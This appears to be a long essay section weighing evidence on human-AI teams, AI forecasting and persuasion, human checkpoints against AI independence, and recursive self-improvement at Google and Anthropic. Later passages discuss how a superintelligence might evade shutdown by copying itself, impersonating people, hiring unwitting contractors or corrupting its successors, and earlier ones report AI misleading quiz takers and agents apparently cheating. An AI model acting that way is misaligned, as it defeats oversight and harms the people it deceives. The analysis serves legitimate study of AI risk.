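AI helps people, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

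One of the experiments tested the same arrangement on different tasks. The AI alone correctly judged 73% of hotel reviews as real or fake and correctly classified 73% of bird pictures. People alone got 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds right. People working with the AI got 69% of the reviews right, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

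A rough calculation supports this. Assume that people and AI make mistakes independently and that a team always chooses one of their two answers. The choice then matters only when exactly one answer is right. For the hotel reviews, a team that always followed the AI would have been right in 69% of those cases, but the teams' score implies that they chose correctly in only about 60%. For the birds, a team that always kept the person's answer would have been right in 61% of those cases, and the teams' score implies that they chose correctly in about 86%.

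In general, if a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the person improves on the AI only by choosing correctly in more than this share of such cases:

a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions and make errors independently. If the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that share rises to 96%. As AI improves, people who don't improve will therefore find it increasingly hard to contribute by checking its answers, as happened in chess.

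In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Most of these experiments used a poor way of working together, though. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their teams did slightly better than either member alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't, though other differences between the studies could explain this.

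Researchers and AI agents divided the work of the 2026 analysis itself. The agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers designed the procedure and checked samples of 30 papers at each step.

The analyses also leave out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it provides little evidence about the strongest AI models of late 2026. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically gain whatever abilities their AI has. In the model's terms, ℓ has usually been above zero in tasks where AI is better than people.

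People can also keep their jobs without outperforming AI. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of radiology, where jobs are growing although there is no known task at which radiologists beat AI.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Kapoor and Narayanan made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance makes some error unavoidable and that people were already close to the minimum.

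Researchers often score the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that then occurs scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better. In ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes as a continuously updated test, AI models predict events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. It compares their forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction.

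The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best AI systems were probably level with them by July 2026. The results were more consistent with a tie than with AI being ahead.

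Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, rejected the comparison in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human scores all come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Another problem is that forecasters in part of the test receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters, nearly all of those with enough data, scored worse than the price they had received. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested, so copying the price would have been a strong strategy for a human or a machine.

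The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human baseline by having professional forecasters compete against AI bots each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the series below. A negative score means the team of bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
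| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as last summer's about 94% of the time. The best individual people still have a small lead over the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

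Other evidence is more favourable to AI but less reliable. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the Metaculus Cup, another of the site's tournaments, in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes such stories, but people whose bots lost everything are less likely to talk about it.

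The prediction about forecasting has barely held so far. AI has not clearly beaten trained people, but it caught up from far behind in about a year. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about unavoidable error, AI should soon stop improving at roughly the human level. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be there. In 1980, someone looking for the limit would have chosen the level of professional pundits, but superforecasters later surpassed them, and teams of superforecasters did better still.

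These contests also don't settle how AI compares with people who use it. A forecaster who can see a bot's answer can at least copy it, just as they can copy the market price. A useful experiment would give professional forecasters the best bots and test whether they forecast better than the bots alone.

The evidence against the persuasion prediction is stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan had dismissed earlier tests because people risked almost nothing by being persuaded, at most a £20 bonus that they could give to charity. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an experiment that paid people for correct quiz answers while a human or an AI model tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. The AI model was more successful than the human persuaders, who were paid for success, and the people it led to wrong answers earned less.

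The quiz takers did act against their own interests, but only because they believed bad advice, and only small sums were at stake. Persuading a guard to open a door that he knows should stay shut may be much harder. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as already false or soon to be. That is too strong for forecasting. For persuasion, it depends on whether deceiving people about their interests counts as persuading them to act against those interests.

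### AI as a maker of tools

Even an AI that forecasts and persuades better than anyone has little power if it can't use tools. A language model produces only text, but surrounding software, called a scaffold, can turn that text into action. For example, when the model writes a certain keyword, the scaffold runs an internet search and returns the results to the model. The forecasting bots are mostly ordinary models with scaffolds that guide them through a long research process, so people's toolmaking contributes to their results.

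AI agents also write their own tools, and they don't need hands to do it. An agent that has to sort a million records can write a program to do it, run the program and fix the errors. If it then writes a second program to test the first, it is using one tool to improve another. This is much closer to human toolmaking than anything crows or capuchins do.

In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines. Google had also built software to restart agents that got stuck, and had added safeguards after an earlier run in which agents appeared to cheat. Simple operating systems are a common student project, so the agents could have copied existing code, and Google released neither the code nor the records that would show whether they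 did. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still accept that the project adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Stronger models have appeared since.

Physical tools are harder, partly because much of the knowledge behind them is tacit, meaning people have it but can't fully put it into words. The Polar Inuit who lost their kayaks remembered what a kayak was but couldn't build one. An AI that has read every manual for a machine may similarly lack what a technician has learned from how it sounds and feels.

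AI can gain such knowledge through practice, but practice in the physical world is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. A car can't learn by crashing the way a program can learn by losing millions of harmless games. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so the delay comes from how much data current AI needs, and it could shrink. This is a good reply about learning, but AI would still need robots to act in the physical world.

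Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that robotics would keep lagging behind AI. Software can be copied in moments, but every new robot requires metal, motors and assembly. The AI Futures Project agrees that building robots and refitting factories would be a greater obstacle than office work, but thinks it could be overcome, especially with AI helping with the engineering and paperwork. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so an AI couldn't remove them just by improving itself.

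### Electricity, chips and checkpoints

AI also depends on people for its existence. To survive without them, Richards and colleagues write, it would have to take over mining, shipping, the metals trade, power stations, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and the logistics connecting them. A superintelligent AI could safely decide that people were superfluous only once all of this was automated. Each major step towards this would be a visible checkpoint at which people could stop. Until then, they argue, the AI would want to preserve people, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

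People depend on plants and still clear forests, so the comparison with plants is less comforting than it sounds. Being needed gives power only to those who can withhold what others need. Unlike trees, electricity workers have this power because they can go on strike.

How quickly this power could take effect depends on what people withheld. A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup supply runs out, but one that receives no new chips can run for years on those it has. Withholding chips would therefore do more to slow the growth of AI than to stop an AI that was already dangerous.

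The owners of the chips would also have to agree. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI from spreading as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons. It is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and rival countries can match the leaders within months.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticise the checkpoints argument in detail. They distinguish checkpoints before anyone builds a superintelligence from those after, and put little trust in the later ones because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause enormous damage.

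Most of these methods would let an AI use human industry without freeing it from human labour. In the model, they increase s, the share of people's tools that the AI can use. An AI that hired contractors through a front company would still need them, but they would have no reason to refuse because they wouldn't know they were working for an AI. Dependence protects people much less if they don't know who depends on them. But Swoboda and colleagues also assume much of what they need to show, because they define a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including manipulation. A weaker AI might be dangerous and still fail at some of these things.

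Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". But developers would have to recognise in time that they were about to build one, and new abilities have often surprised them. They would also have to cooperate. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory paused.

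Automating industry raises the same problem. Mines and factories are hard to hide, so people would probably notice when machines took them over. But a company automates a mine to reduce costs, and no single mine makes AI independent of people. As long as one essential stage still needs human workers, those workers can interrupt the whole production chain. They lose that power when the last such stage is automated, and that step might look like a minor improvement at a plant where everything else already runs by itself.

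## AI that helps to build better AI

No company can yet run a mine or a chip factory without people, but AI companies have already automated part of their own research. If feedback explains human dominance and the same holds for AI, whoever has the fastest feedback loop should get further and further ahead of everyone else.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could build a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. AI researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term broadly enough to include cases in which people still do almost all the work. In that sense the process has begun, but how strong it is remains an open question.

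### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, training data and everything else about AI except the chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips run AI that designs better robots.

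| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Possible growth before physical limits | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a leading model | 10 trillion-fold | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months, to make enough of the new chips | A further million-fold | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | A further 100,000-fold | About 80% |

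The growth figures are for "effective" computing power, so software that does the same work on half as many chips counts as a doubling. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. These estimates are judgements based partly on past research, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Software will probably come first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on specialists who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, so AI has less to learn from. The software loop is therefore the fastest, but its feedback is also the most likely to be too weak.

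### The measure r

When companies first automate a loop, progress speeds up. Whether it then keeps speeding up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Let R be all the research done so far and A the efficiency of the software, both starting at 1. Then

A = R^r

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But for A to double again, the researchers must do 2^(1/r) times as much work as they did for the last doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

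2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. This is less than 1 only if r is above 1. (In the general growth equation, φ is 2 − 1/r.) The table assumes that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 32 years | 9,000 years |
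| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 1.3 years |

The values 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 are the low, central and high estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of software range from 0.8 to 3.5. The current evidence is thus compatible both with progress that nearly stops and with progress that becomes uncontrollable in little more than a year.

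Even the fast cases involve no sudden jump. Kapoor and Narayanan expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that gradual change can still be fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is gradual if one looks at it a millimetre at a time.

Ord makes two criticisms of this kind of model. One is that it describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. It counts the AI researchers the chips can run, much as Kremer's model counts people, and treats each one's ability as fixed. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI could also improve its own intelligence.

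The other criticism is that the model lets each cycle become as short as the mathematics requires. An AI that takes three months to train can't produce a trained successor every week. If the cycle can't shrink, the formula's infinite growth is impossible, but growth could still be very fast. For example, if efficiency doubled in the first three months, quadrupled in the next three, grew eightfold in the three after that and continued this pattern, it would be about a thousand times higher after one year and 69 billion times higher after two. Ord thinks growth would more likely stop accelerating once developers could no longer shorten the cycle. Some improvements have much shorter cycles, since developers can adjust a trained model without training a new one from the beginning.

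Computing power also limits the loop, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI researchers need them to think. Suppose that efficiency doubles twice (r = 2) when the number of researchers and the number of experiments both double, and that the two matter equally. Doubling only the researchers then doubles efficiency once, which puts the loop exactly at the threshold. If experiments matter more than researchers, the loop slows down. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is for a doubling of thinking alone, but nobody has yet tested it with a very large AI workforce and a fixed number of chips.

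More researchers may also end up working on the same ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. AI systems that do research could make this worse if they are trained on the same papers, although a company could also tell thousands of them to pursue unfashionable ideas.

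### AlphaEvolve and Google's code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early working example of the software loop. People give it a program and an automatic way to score the results. Gemini, Google's language model, then proposes changes, and the programs that score best become the starting point for further changes. One of the resulting programs schedules work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up one of the calculations in Gemini's training by 23%, which reduced the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, a small contribution to the chip technology loop.

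Gemini helped speed up Gemini's training, but the gain was small. A 23% improvement to one calculation cut the training time by only 1%. That calculation must therefore have taken up roughly 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1%. The method also depends on automatic scoring, and a computer can't score a new theory of learning as easily as it can time a calculation, which takes seconds.

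The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. According to the news site Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Decrypt also reported that Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

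A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

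Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research every year just to maintain its pace, and AI may be supplying the increase. AI would then be a major factor in Google's gains without speeding them up. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can turn one advance into several models of different sizes and speeds. The company also has reasons to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in a newspaper interview.

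### Anthropic's pace

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI models, estimates that coding agents have therefore more than doubled the average researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. As a rough check, suppose output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, in the sense that

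output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If code counts for only a third, the factor is 2. Both results assume that each line is as useful as before, which is doubtful. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which AI agents increased the amount of code but not the amount of software shipped.

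METR has since published a broader study of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

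METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. An increase from 1 to 1.9 would then include about 0.7 from AI and 0.2 from everything else. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. But Anthropic could also have gained from better staff or a few lucky ideas.

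Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In an August document, Anthropic had given a slightly lower public estimate, saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August document.

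In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

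A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1, because progress speeds up whatever r is when a company first automates part of its research. If r is below 1, the pace later falls unless the company keeps adding chips and people. Testing whether r is above 1 would require seeing whether progress keeps accelerating after a laboratory has automated most of the work, and no laboratory has reached that point.

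Public models also hint at faster progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. This was above the trend and beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. A few more releases should show whether the trend has steepened.

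### Intel's faster chips

Sceptics point out that machines have been helping to improve machines for decades without causing an explosion. In 2010 the writer and software engineer Ramez Naam gave the example of Intel, whose engineers use computers to design its next chips. The new chips make the computers faster, and the faster computers can run better simulations and do more of the design work. Naam regarded Intel as a superintelligence, since its teams of people and computers could do things no individual could. Yet Intel's growth had slowed, as had Google's. Naam concluded that positive feedback meets negative feedback, which slows growth.

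Vinding extends the argument to the whole economy. In his view, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. Intel, for example, depends on suppliers, power stations and customers, and contributes only modestly to the system that supports it. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, a shortage of chips or energy would soon hold them back.

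The usual reply is that people remained the slow step at Intel. Better chips sped up the simulations, but they didn't make the engineers think faster or give the company more engineers. If the engineers' work takes a tenth of the total time and can't be sped up, even infinitely fast computers make the whole process at most ten times faster.

The history of chips supports this reply. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was close to 5. Davidson and colleagues also get about 5 when they measure computing power per dollar. A value this far above 1 would have caused an explosion if faster chips had automatically produced more researchers. They didn't, so the loop was incomplete despite Intel's strong returns to research.

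In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky described what a complete loop might look like. If chip speeds double after every two years of work, and the researchers are programs running on those chips, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. All the doublings together take four years. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling needs about 15% more research than the last, but this only lengthens the total to just under five years.

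The calculation leaves out everything Vinding considers important. Nobody can test a new chip before a factory has made it, and a factory doesn't work twice as fast just because the designers do. The Intel example is therefore a good guide to laboratories where people still steer most of the work, and to any loop that needs new factories, but a much weaker guide to software that AI improves by itself on existing chips.

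In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, by contrast, already puts it slightly above that threshold. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic, published six weeks later, weaken that claim, although one company doubling its pace does not amount to runaway acceleration.

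### One project or many

Even if the feedback is strong, the benefits may not stay with the project that produces them. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one small team's AI could improve itself until it surpassed the rest of the world. He expected a few deep insights about design to matter most, and doubted that rival AIs with different designs could use each other's improvements.

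Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, made in different places and then traded, copied or leaked. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improved one another so well that it could outgrow the whole economy. To do so, it would have to improve all its tools faster than everyone else combined improved theirs. Hanson thought this very unlikely. Farming and industry had both sped up growth enormously, but other people had learned or bought the techniques, and no single village or firm had taken over the world.

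Developments since then have supported Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human-written material, and companies quickly adopt one another's methods, as Hanson's view would suggest. But a single general design has proved useful for a huge range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than a collection of specialised tools would be. The best models also come from companies with vast data centres, which rules out the small team for now.

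Several AI projects still have similar capabilities. About a week after Epoch AI reported the record for Claude Fable 5.2, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record. The tie would be surprising if AI were rapidly accelerating progress at Anthropic alone. If Anthropic had doubled a pace of 14 points a year while its rivals kept the old pace, it would have gained about 14 points on them within a year. But Anthropic may have begun the year behind, or its rivals may have sped up too. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, and suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents are also speeding up OpenAI's research, though unevenly.

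Companies that compete closely now may not do so later. Suppose two companies are three months apart, the first doubling takes six months, and neither copies the other. With r at 1, the leader's software stays 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. With r at 1.2, the ratio grows to 2.4 after three years and 8.5 after four. With r at 3.6, it passes 5 within fourteen months. Copying would keep the gap smaller, but the leader can make copying harder by using its best models only inside the company, where rivals can't study their answers. Ord also warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

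### What cultural history adds

Two other participants in this dispute use the history of human culture to argue that a single AI project is unlikely to leave everyone else behind. Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, accepts Henrich's account of human success and, like Vinding, thinks the step to cumulative culture can happen only once. He argues that an AI slightly better than people at adding to culture would have no reason to start a separate civilisation. It would work within the human economy, like a brilliant professor whom employers could copy, and everyone who dealt with it would share some of the benefit.

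One participant in the same discussion replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI might need very little from the human economy. It could perhaps work out how to build microscopic robots from known physics and existing machines, as if solving a puzzle. If so, it could learn from human culture and then do without it. The history of technology is evidence against this, since even intelligent people have usually needed many trials to make a new device work. But an AI could run some of those trials in simulation, so whether it could succeed this way would depend on how much the simulations left out.

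In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, argues much as Ngo does that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build a technological culture, whereas AI developers look for useful abilities from the start. He adds that competitors invest heavily in anything that shows promise, so he expects that before any AI is strong enough to take over the economy, slightly weaker AI will have transformed it. As a test, he predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

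If Christiano is right, the first very powerful AI will face opponents whose AI is nearly as powerful. His argument is strongest for abilities that developers can measure and sell. A laboratory could still discover by chance a method that makes AI much better at research, and keep it secret while the improved AI helps to build its successor. The history of culture doesn't rule this out, since early humans also had abilities whose consequences nobody could have predicted.

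### Who would hold the power

The kind of loop affects who would benefit most. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion in software alone to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If chip technology also has to improve, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have a larger share of that power, because AI laboratories would need their equipment and expertise. A loop that requires many new factories would favour countries that can build them quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

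An early lead in software could therefore run out before it became permanent. A company that had found most of the available software improvements would need more or better chips, and the owners of chip factories could sell to its rivals or demand a share of control. But if software alone can improve a millionfold before those improvements run out, the leading company may be able to buy the factories or steal their designs.

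The leading company might not control what it builds, either. Ord points out that a single AI with its own goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors if it helped to design them. People could check its work, as they still do for most code changes at Google, but each check takes time, and a company that wants to improve its AI as fast as possible has a reason to remove these checks.
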